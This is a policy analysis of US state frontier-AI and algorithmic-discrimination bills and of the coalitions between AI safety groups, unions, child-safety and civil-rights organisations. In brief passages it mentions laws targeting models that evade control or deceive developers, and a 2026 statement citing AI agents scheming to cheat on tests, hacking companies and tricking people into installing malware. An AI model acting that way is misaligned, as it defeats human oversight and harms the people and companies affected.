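| Total | 39 | 54 | 48 | 23 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, is counted here as a safety group, and "others" includes the California Democratic Party and the ethics funder Omidyar Network. Moving a few names would not change the pattern, though. Four groups concerned with present harms supported SB 1047 in June 2024, and 26 were on the Assembly's 2025 list of SB 53 supporters, where they outnumbered the safety groups almost two to one.

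Most of the growth came from child-safety organisations, many of which seem to have joined at the same time. Eleven groups on the Assembly list that work on children, youth or privacy are missing from the Senate list, which staff had verified two days earlier. All eleven signed the letter to Newsom two weeks later. This looks like one successful recruiting drive, which would be weaker evidence of commitment than eleven separate decisions to work on frontier risk.

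The California Federation of Labor Unions and two technology-accountability groups, TechEquity Action and Tech Oversight California, endorsed SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. The best-known critics of that idea did not join them. AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and the ACLU are missing from both 2025 lists, as is any national organisation that works mainly on racial discrimination. Wiener's coalition grew by adding groups that had taken little part in the academic dispute.

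Ten of the 39 supporters of SB 1047 appear again on the Assembly's list for SB 53. Three of the four ethics-side groups backed SB 53 too (Economic Security, SEIU and Indivisible), as did the Iron Workers, who had been on an earlier list for SB 1047. Only three of the 13 safety groups clearly did so (Apart Research, Nonlinear and Redwood Research). The numbers are small, and several of the missing safety groups were student societies or training programmes with little reason to follow every bill. Still, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 did not deter most of the few ethics-side groups that had backed it.

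### What each partner gained

The safety groups gained the most. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The rule that perhaps best matches the safety camp's concerns requires developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* describes this rule as the first of its kind in the world.

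Whistleblower protection had supporters on both sides for different reasons. Unions have long defended workers who report their employers, and safety groups depend on insiders because so much frontier research is secret. The final text of SB 53, though, protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It does not cover an engineer who reports that a model ranks Black job applicants lower. Older California law already protects employees who report suspected illegality, so that engineer may not need SB 53, but ethics groups cannot count the bill's whistleblower protection as a gain.

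CalCompute was Economic Security's main gain. A 14-member consortium is to design it, with three seats for labour representatives and three for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. These seats give the ethics side a formal but insecure place in the law. The consortium starts work only if legislators fund it, and its task is to deliver a plan by January 2027, so nobody has committed to building the cluster. The University of California may accept private donations for it, despite FLI's warning in 2024. The pricing rules that Economic Security had praised in SB 1047 did not return. CalCompute was also not much of a concession by anyone, since even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 1047, had commended it.

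SB 53 does not count algorithmic discrimination as a catastrophic risk or a critical incident. If a tenant-screening model wrongly rejected 100,000 people, its developer would not have to report it. Groups such as TechEquity therefore supported a bill that did little for their own main cause, which is some evidence of reciprocity. But endorsing the bill required little of them, and many had a general interest in establishing that states may regulate AI companies at all. Whether safety groups supported bills on discrimination is a better measure of reciprocity.

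### The cuts of September 2025

SB 53 had been stronger in the summer. The Assembly committee had added yearly independent audits from 2030, and its July analysis of *SB 53* described protection for contractors as well as employees. Wiener narrowed the bill on 5 September to meet opponents' concerns. The changes included:

- removing the independent audits;
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
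- taking contractors out of the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers and auditors uncovered;
- raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- replacing the Attorney General's power to update the bill's scope with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology;
- keeping assessments of models used inside a company confidential, with only summaries going to the state;
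- barring cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models.

One change, however, made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The cut in the penalty looks even larger compared with SB 1047, which could have imposed a $10 million penalty for a first offence involving the cheapest model it covered.

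Safety groups lost the audits, which FLI had asked for in 2024, arguing that companies should not assess themselves. Labour lost protection for contractors, who often have the least job security, and public accountability groups lost access to the internal assessments. The ban on local rules is awkward for a coalition that had just spent the summer telling Congress not to override the states. CalCompute remained intact, probably because it had no budget and so threatened nobody.

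None of the partners seems to have objected publicly. All three sponsors kept their names on the bill. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that, according to Encode, the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. After the 2024 veto, the sponsors had good reason to accept what Newsom would sign. The official support lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Assembly committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to reconsider after the changes. EPIC, a national privacy group that is on neither list, noted afterwards that the bill had lost several testing and safety requirements, but its summary of the law did not criticize the sponsors.

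The alliance survived a bad week in which several partners lost something at once, as the governor and the industry pushed against nearly everything that would cost companies money. This was a modest test, because no partner had to choose between its own clause and another partner's.

### The argument from social media

The letter of 24 September came after the cuts, so its 23 signatories almost certainly knew what remained in the bill. Encode organised it with Design It For Us, a youth-led campaign for safer online platforms. Sixteen of the signatories work on children, young people or the harms of social media. Encode and the Midas Project are the only safety groups among them. Secure AI Project and Economic Security did not sign.

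The signatories argue that policymakers failed to see the dangers of social media fifteen years ago and that a generation of young people suffered for it. The same companies now lead the race to build advanced AI. Whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, had no legal protection when they came forward, and they might have done so years earlier under rules like those in SB 53. Millions of young people already use the most advanced models through existing apps, so the signatories conclude that California should not repeat the mistake.

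Part of this argument applies to both concerns. Whether the danger is an eating disorder or an engineered virus, the company usually learns of it first and has a reason to keep quiet. Requiring companies to disclose risks and protecting insiders who report them helps in both cases. A parents' group can accept this argument without any opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction, and the argument also gives the group a reason to care about the next transparency bill.

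The argument fails because social media hurt children gradually and one at a time, while SB 53 is written for single incidents with dozens of casualties. A whistleblower like Frances Haugen who had evidence that a chatbot worsened teenagers' depression would probably get no protection from the bill, unless her job was to manage catastrophic risk and the company had also broken its own framework or misled the public about it. The letter therefore overstates what the bill offers parents. An earlier letter, which the three sponsors and 31 others sent to legislators on 7 August and Encode AI published, named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The September letter mentions "catastrophic risk", the bill's main concern, only in passing, and includes none of these specific dangers or any mention of discrimination.

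The September letter also repeats much of the earlier one. Whole passages about the working group's report are almost word for word the same, including an outdated statement that companies would report incidents to the Attorney General. The amendments of 5 September had redirected those reports to the Office of Emergency Services, as the letter's first page states. The letter adds a new opening about children to the sponsors' existing case. This is normal in lobbying, and StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reported the letter as a coalition's appeal. But the reuse suggests that most signatories agreed to a text and did not help to work out a common position.

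### Encode, the group in the middle

Encode is the only organisation on both the June 2024 list for SB 1047 and the letter of September 2025. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was a high-school student in California. Her first campaign was about algorithmic justice and had no connection to frontier models. It opposed Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised estimates of whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. Opponents feared that the estimates would repeat the racial bias in police and court records, and voters rejected the measure.

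Encode moved towards frontier risk in 2023, when it and FLI wrote a licensing proposal that covered both bias and loss of control. Its letter supporting SB 1047 a year later discussed national security, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, but did not mention bias. By 2025 it had dropped "Justice" from its name and was calling itself Encode or Encode AI. Its general counsel by then was Calvin, a lawyer who had lobbied for the Center for AI Safety's action fund.

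One could say that Encode left the ethics camp for the safety camp and kept its old contacts, but those contacts are still valuable. Encode could approach youth and parents' groups as one of their own, which would have been harder for a group known for warning about extinction. It also had recent practice, having led five open letters in six weeks during that summer's moratorium fight, with more than 150 organisations between them. Wiener's second coalition was larger than his first partly because Encode knew whom to call. This also means that much of the link between the child-safety groups and frontier policy depends on one small organisation.

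## Did the California coalition form again in New York, Illinois and Republican-led states?

Only part of the California coalition formed again. Secure AI Project and Encode, two of the three organisations that sponsored SB 53, took the same kind of bill to other states, and parents' groups backed such bills in New York and Utah. The unions and economic-justice groups that had broadened the California coalition were not prominent elsewhere, and neither were civil-rights groups. Democratic-led New York and Illinois enacted their bills, while those in Republican-led Utah and Tennessee failed.

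### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the bill. According to the Transparency Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* (2025), it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train or used more than a set amount of computation. Developers had to adopt safety protocols, review them every year and guard against "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $30 million for repeat violations.

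The most visible supporters of RAISE were technology-accountability and parents' groups. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), whose California affiliate endorsed SB 53, worked with ParentsTogether to organise a letter to Governor Kathy Hochul from more than 150 New York parents. In November, the project had also co-signed a coalition letter arguing that RAISE would provide the protections that nobody enacted when social media first appeared. Child-safety groups had made the same argument to Newsom in September. It had the same weakness in New York, because RAISE was about biological weapons and large-scale automated crime.

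Tech Oversight's account of the campaign names no union or civil-rights organisation, though some may have signed the November letter. The bill closest to civil-rights groups' concerns that session was S1169, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination and would have let people ask for a human to review an automated decision. The legislature adjourned in June 2025 without passing it. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview by the start-up lobby group Engine, reports that the Senate passed the bill in the 2026 session and sent it to the Assembly.

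Lawmakers weakened RAISE before Hochul signed it that December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that after fierce opposition they removed a requirement that developers use outside evaluators. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used any. According to Engine, the final law is close to SB 53. It is stricter about reporting serious incidents, giving developers 72 hours where California usually allows 15 days. But CSIS notes that RAISE has no whistleblower protection, the part of the California bills that had most obviously appealed to both unions and safety groups.

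Tech Oversight called the signing a "key victory" over the industry. Supporters had some reason to celebrate, because a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit) backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had made Bores its first named target. The statement did not mention the loss of the outside evaluations, just as the Californian sponsors had not mentioned their own losses three months earlier.

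### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois restored provisions that California and New York had removed from their bills. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the act follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents and register with the state.

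Illinois's law adds a yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. The audits begin in 2028. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework and promises to follow it, and outsiders may not learn that it has broken that promise until after an incident or a leak. An auditor can check before anything goes wrong. However, a company with an undemanding framework could follow it perfectly and pass the audit.

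Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a technology trade group, argued that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Scott Wisor, Secure AI Project's policy director, replied that there were ways to audit the companies. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Rewind 93.5 that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could both do it. Kudon's objection supports delaying the audit rule more than dropping it, because few firms will train auditors if nobody is required to buy audits.

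Secure AI Project also requested amendments to SB 315, as did Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The resulting changes clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect trade secrets. They also confirmed that private citizens could not sue under the act, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills in the past, endorsed SB 315. One commentator told WTTW News that the bill was a positive step but still a low baseline.

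No ethics group appears in a comparable role in public accounts of these negotiations. Reporters tend to quote whoever speaks at a hearing, so others may have supported the bill without attracting notice. But SB 315 has no known counterpart to CalCompute, the public computing cluster that gave Economic Security a stake in the California bills. The Illinois bill may even have set back the ethics side. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a clause that overrides local AI regulation. If the clause applies beyond frontier models, Chicago could not write its own rules for tenant-screening software.

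The coalition behind the strictest of the three laws therefore looks like the narrowest. Safety groups may need ethics groups less once the largest developers stop fighting a bill.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Better Utah, a progressive advocacy group, lists it among the bills it supports. According to the group's summary, developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those running chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have had to publish child protection plans. HB 286 thus had a section for parents' groups, to whom SB 53 had offered very little.

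The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) record that Fiefia presented the bill with Wisor and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Speakers from six parents' and child-safety organisations supported it, including Utah Parents United and Smartphone Free Childhood US. The six overlapped slightly, because Melissa McKay, who spoke as president of one, was also policy director of another. The trade association TechNet and the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, opposed the bill. No civil-rights group spoke, and the committee approved the bill 8–0.

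Encode and Secure AI Project commissioned a survey from Public Opinion Strategies that found more than 90% support for every component of the bill, according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?*. Encode then quoted the survey in mass text messages, in which it urged Utahns to press their representatives and blamed "an unelected White House bureaucrat" for the opposition. Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, a critical account in a conservative outlet, reports that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 days before he introduced the bill. Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist.

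Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reports, as the survey's main result, that 90% of voters wanted developers to adopt protocols to manage critical risks and protect children. The survey deserves some caution because few people would oppose such protocols unless they had also heard an argument against them.

On 12 February the White House sent Utah's leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It gave no legal reasons. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside, but the bill's history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House had already done so on 5 February. House leaders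 had cancelled the vote because of unresolved questions, according to the Deseret News (2026). The bill had therefore stalled before the memo was sent, although private pressure may have helped stall it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. HB 286 never got a floor vote and died when the session ended on 6 March.

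Utah's leaders had meanwhile offered the child-safety groups an easier alternative. House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News that Fiefia's other bill, on chatbots, would move forward "for sure". Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore argued that the state could protect children better by regulating products than by regulating the underlying models.

The groups kept fighting for HB 286 anyway. About a dozen of them wrote to legislative leaders the following week, according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026), and the Child First Policy Center paid for billboards telling David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, to stay away. One design cited a figure of 90% public support, which matches the safety groups' survey. This took more effort than signing Encode's letter in California, but the groups sacrificed little, since they were defending their own section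 of the bill and did not have to give up the chatbot bill.

Other conservatives objected to the White House's intervention. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, called it "incredibly aggressive". More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The libertarian-leaning Libertas Institute, however, said that companies would find HB 286 very difficult to comply with.

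### The Tennessee campaign

Encode and Secure AI Project used much the same methods in Tennessee. Both registered lobbyists there before two Republicans, Senator Ken Yager and Deputy House Speaker Jason Zachary, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that the two organisations also ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety. Its organisers were based in Washington and San Francisco, although its name suggests a local membership group. The group promoted a commissioned poll showing overwhelming support for the bill. The *Examiner* describes mass texting only in Utah.

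The sponsors presented their bill mainly as protection for children. Their press release, reproduced in the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*, discussed teenagers' suicides at length and mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons only near the end. The penalties reflected the opposite priority. A large frontier developer could have faced up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while a chatbot provider could have faced up to $50,000 per violation, according to LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026). The release named no civil-rights organisation, and none featured in news coverage of the campaign.

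Yager told a committee on 7 April that he had amended the bill at the White House's suggestion and that it now regulated "only chatbots", according to Axios' report on White House pressure in Republican states (2026). StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* instead reports that the bill still imposed duties on large frontier developers but defined catastrophic risk more narrowly. Andrew Doris, an analyst at Secure AI Project, defended the revised bill before a state advisory council and said it fell within the administration's exceptions for child safety.

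If Yager was right, a safety group was campaigning for a bill that had lost its frontier provisions. That would be a considerable favour to parents' groups, though it could also have been an attempt to get something out of months of lobbying. By StateScoop's account, however, Secure AI Project had only accepted a weaker version of its own policy.

The bill failed despite the concessions. The House passed it 94–0 on 16 April, but the Senate had sent its version back to committee the day before, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), and the bill went no further. In Nebraska, where Encode and Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in about ten weeks, legislators also narrowed a similar bill to cover only chatbots.

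### Which partners reappear

| State and bill | Lead organisations | Civil-rights participation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Tech Oversight Project, ParentsTogether | None reported | Enacted December 2025, without compulsory outside evaluation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Secure AI Project | None reported | Enacted July 2026, with annual audits |
| Utah, HB 286 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Child First Policy Center | None at the committee hearing | Died March 2026 without a floor vote |
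| Tennessee, HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Encode, Secure AI Project | None reported | Passed the House, died in the Senate in April 2026 |

Only Utah's entry on civil-rights groups comes from an official list of speakers, so the others are less certain. AI ethics groups seem to be a regular part of the frontier coalition only if the term includes parents' and child-safety groups, which took part in both Democratic-led and Republican-led states. Unions, economic-justice groups and technology-accountability groups appeared mainly in California, though Tech Oversight was also active in New York, so their involvement seems to be specific to Democratic-led states. Civil-rights groups were marginal in California too, so party control cannot fully explain their absence.

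Party control probably explains some of the difference in whether the coalition formed again. Democratic-led states have generally pursued broad rules for automated decisions, while Republican-led states have preferred narrow measures on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). A civil-rights group in Tennessee or Utah therefore has fewer AI bills on its own issues to work on, and fewer occasions to meet the safety groups' lobbyists.

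A visible civil-rights partner could also be a liability in Republican-led states, so a safety group that wants Republican votes has good reason to keep its distance from the allies who would help it most in California. The *Examiner* tried to discredit Encode in Utah by pointing to its staff's Democratic connections and to old blog posts, since removed, about racism in algorithms, the subject Encode first campaigned on. Encode's officers answered that the group was nonpartisan. When Fiefia introduced HB 286, Encode issued a statement about families and social media.

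The same safety groups thus campaign in one state after another, while most of their partners change. Utah Parents United and California's unions have both worked alongside Encode, but there is no sign that they have worked with each other or would agree on much if they did. This arrangement suits a campaign that needs a majority in each state legislature. The partners have few obligations to one another, and the safety groups could replace one set with another as state politics change.

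### The sponsors' statement of September 2026

The sponsors of the successful bills have formed their own group. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued on 3 September, called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The laboratories would negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it, so that progress on safety could overtake the race to build more capable systems. The other signatories were Wiener of California and the two Illinois sponsors, Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen. The five cited recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malware.

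They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They were turning to the companies, they said, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want coordinated pacing to replace state, federal or international action. The request is closer to the 2023 pause letter than to their three laws, which require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits, but do not slow development.

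The statement does not mention discrimination, civil rights, workers or children. The omission is understandable in a one-page response to a particular alarm, and its signatories were legislators, not the organisations that had lobbied for their bills. But parents who wrote to the governor about their children had helped Gounardes and Bores win in New York, and nine months later the two legislators described the danger entirely in the safety camp's terms.

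## Do the same groups campaign on both frontier risk and discrimination?

Some groups campaign on both, but nearly all of them come from the ethics side. Several unions, consumer groups and technology-accountability groups have backed both frontier bills and bills against algorithmic discrimination. The best-known AI safety groups have mostly not campaigned on discrimination, though they haven't opposed the bills. The large civil-rights organisations have not joined campaigns on frontier risk. The two camps cooperate more easily against chatbots that harm children.

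### California's AB 1018

California offers the fairest test because its legislature was considering a frontier bill, SB 53, and a discrimination bill, AB 1018, in the same week of September 2025. AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers software that makes or helps make important decisions about people. EPIC (2025) compares it to Colorado's AI Act.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. Developers would have had to test each system every year for accuracy and for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups, even if unintended. A landlord, employer or hospital using the system would have had to tell people about it before and after a decision, and let them correct mistakes and appeal. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. The committee illustrated the problem with a recruiting tool that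 Amazon had trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

AB 1018 had 57 supporters on 8 September 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). Neither Encode nor any of the 15 AI safety groups on the Senate's list for SB 53, which staff checked a day later, registered as a supporter or opponent of AB 1018.

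Eight organisations supported both bills:

- Economic Security California Action
- SEIU California
- the California Federation of Labor Unions
- TechEquity Action
- Tech Oversight
- Oakland Privacy
- Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online
- the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy

All eight are ethics groups, and they make up nearly half of the 17 ethics groups on the Senate's list for SB 53. The sponsors show the same imbalance. Both sponsors of AB 1018, SEIU California and TechEquity, supported SB 53, but only one of SB 53's three sponsors, Economic Security, supported AB 1018.

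Encode's absence from the supporters of AB 1018 is the most surprising, because it was founded to oppose computerised bail decisions. According to the Senate analysis, the bill might have cost California's courts all of their pretrial risk assessment tools, because the tools' developers had little financial reason to comply.

A safety group that supported AB 1018 would have antagonized many more organizations than a union did by supporting SB 53. SB 53 had eight opponents on the Senate's list and AB 1018 had more than 80, including banks, insurers, hospitals, the state's Judicial Council and several local chambers of commerce. A frontier bill regulates a handful of developers, while a discrimination bill affects most of the economy. Some of AB 1018's opponents did not object to frontier regulation. The University of California, for example, supported SB 53 but opposed AB 1018, which its health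 system expected to cost $42 million to implement and about $24 million a year after that.

Amendments on 5 September had also moved the bill further from what the safety groups work on by excluding generative AI systems, the kind that frontier developers mostly sell.

Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1018, helped each other more than the safety groups helped AB 1018. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in the Judiciary Committee. Bauer-Kahan presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The Senate then shelved AB 1018 at Wiener's request, according to LegiList's *AB 1018*. This was probably a formality, since Bauer-Kahan had already announced the delay in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), calling it a pause to get the bill right. In the same announcement, TechEquity's Samantha Gordon complained of "massive industry opposition".

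Bauer-Kahan revived AB 1018 in August 2026 in a much weaker form. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), an alert from a business council that opposed the bill, reports that the new version did not require impact assessments or outside audits. Most of the remaining rights applied only to people who had received an unfavourable decision. Even so, the bill did not pass the Senate before the session ended, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. California's main discrimination bill had failed two years in a row, while the frontier bill that AB 1018's sponsors had supported was already law.

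### Automated management at work

SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to notify workers at least 30 days before using an automated system to manage them. It would also have restricted some uses of such systems and given workers a right to appeal. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53.

McNerney tried again with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the bill bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, a ban that no other state has. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the worker must receive a notice.

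The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) listed 31 supporters in May 2026. Most were unions, and the others included TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). No well-known AI safety group was listed among the supporters or opponents. Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

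The unions probably didn't need the safety groups' help on SB 947. It was one of nine AI bills on which labour leaders had campaigned together, telling Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. They won seven of the nine (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). An extra signature from Encode or the Future of Life Institute would have added little to that threat. EFF's review of the session, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji 2026), credited its "labor partners". The safety groups' silence on SB 947 is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than their silence on AB 1018, which needed more support.

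### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado's SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state law on algorithmic discrimination. Ethics groups hoped that other states would copy it, but none did in 2025. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies' use of AI. About 11% dealt with high-risk or automated decisions, and only five of those got beyond one chamber.

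Colorado's own legislators retreated from the act, postponing its start from February to June 2026 and then revising it. According to Gluck and colleagues, opposition to such broad laws came mainly from industry and free-market advocates, who warned that the laws would stifle innovation. AI safety groups' positions are harder to establish in Colorado than in California, but any solidarity they wanted to show with the ethics camp would have mattered most in 2025.

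Connecticut put both camps' concerns into one bill, SB 5. An earlier bill, SB 2, began as a broad measure on high-risk systems, but the state Senate cut it down before it failed in 2025. SB 5 was 97 pages long when it reached a hearing in March 2026. It covered chatbots, automated decisions, worker training and "catastrophic risks" from AI development, according to WSHU's *CT lawmakers consider AI regulation, online safety bills* (2026). The House passed SB 5 on 1 May, and BillTrack50 records the governor's signature on 27 May.

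The final act still combines the two agendas. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) lists employment decisions, AI companions and the safety of frontier models among the act's main subjects. Employers must make disclosures about automated tools used in hiring and employment. The act also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers who report severe risks, according to Mondaq's *Bipartisan Support for AI Regulation in Connecticut*.

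An omnibus bill like SB 5 makes it harder to divide the two camps, because neither can get the provisions it wants without also supporting the other's. But their support for such a bill is weak evidence that they would help each other, because each could support it only for its own provisions.

Bargaining also weakened the employment rules. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, CBIA, the state's main business lobby, takes credit for narrowing the disclosure requirements and for leaving enforcement to the attorney general instead of private lawsuits. A job applicant who suspects that a screening tool is biased therefore depends on the attorney general to act.

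### Chatbots and children

Child-safety bills show that AI safety groups sometimes work on present harms. AB 1064, another bill by Bauer-Kahan, would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the operator had safeguards to stop them from, for example, encouraging self-harm or eating disorders, or having sexual conversations with minors. In May 2025, the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2025) said the bill would create a state board to regulate AI systems for children, but amendments later limited it to companion chatbots.

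Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, and Encode was among more than two dozen organisations that supported it, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). Encode's policy director, Adam Billen, said that leaders had promised not to repeat the mistakes of social media, and named two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

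That statement appeared on 8 September 2025, the same day that Senate staff checked the supporters of AB 1018. The two bills had the same author and were before the same chamber. Encode supported the bill about children but not AB 1018, which is about discrimination, so a lack of staff cannot fully explain its choice. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight supported both bills.

The best evidence of reciprocity in the California record involves Encode and child-safety groups. Sixteen days after Encode spoke up for AB 1064, several children's and parents' organisations signed its letter to Newsom supporting SB 53. Each side helped with a bill that mattered mainly to the other, though nobody has documented a bargain, and some of the groups may have known each other for years.

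Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 but signed SB 243, a narrower law that requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and operators to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. In September 2026 he signed a stronger bill, SB 1119. WilmerHale reports that it requires independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators and lets harmed children or their parents sue. Safety groups had lost an outside audit requirement from SB 53 a year earlier.

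A similar alliance formed around a federal bill, the People-First Chatbot Act, which two House Democrats introduced on 9 July 2026. It would protect chatbot users' privacy and let people sue over harm. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), the federation had written a model bill with EPIC and the children's group Fairplay, mainly for state legislatures. Legislators in seven states, including Louisiana and Vermont, introduced the model bill.

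The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, endorsed the federal bill, as did two established ethics organisations, EPIC and Data & Society. Other endorsers include the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Alondra Nelson, who had tried to reconcile the camps in 2023. But the Alliance is the only well-known safety group on the list, which does not include Encode, the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety.

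Both camps have reasons to campaign on chatbots that don't apply to hiring software. When a company cannot stop its chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide, safety groups have an obvious example of developers failing to control what they build. The issue also appeals to Republicans, who have been wary of discrimination laws. Safety groups that support chatbot bills gain parents' groups as partners for their next frontier bill. Helping a fair-housing group would be harder and would win fewer votes in Utah.

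### Two letters to the Senate

In September 2026, two groups of organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate within two days of each other. Their letters show how broad the frontier coalition has become and who remains outside it.

The 16 September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) is about frontier safety. It asks for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor. It states that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity."

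Twenty organisations signed. Several were safety groups, such as Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but more than half were not. These others included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, which work on consumer protection and corporate power, and Common Cause and Issue One, which work on democratic reform. Malo Bourgon also signed. He is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which has warned of human extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone.

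In 2023, some leading figures in the ethics camp dismissed existential risk as hype. In 2026, established consumer groups signed a text that describes it as plausible. Some of these groups had also worked on discrimination. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project all supported AB 1018 in 2025.

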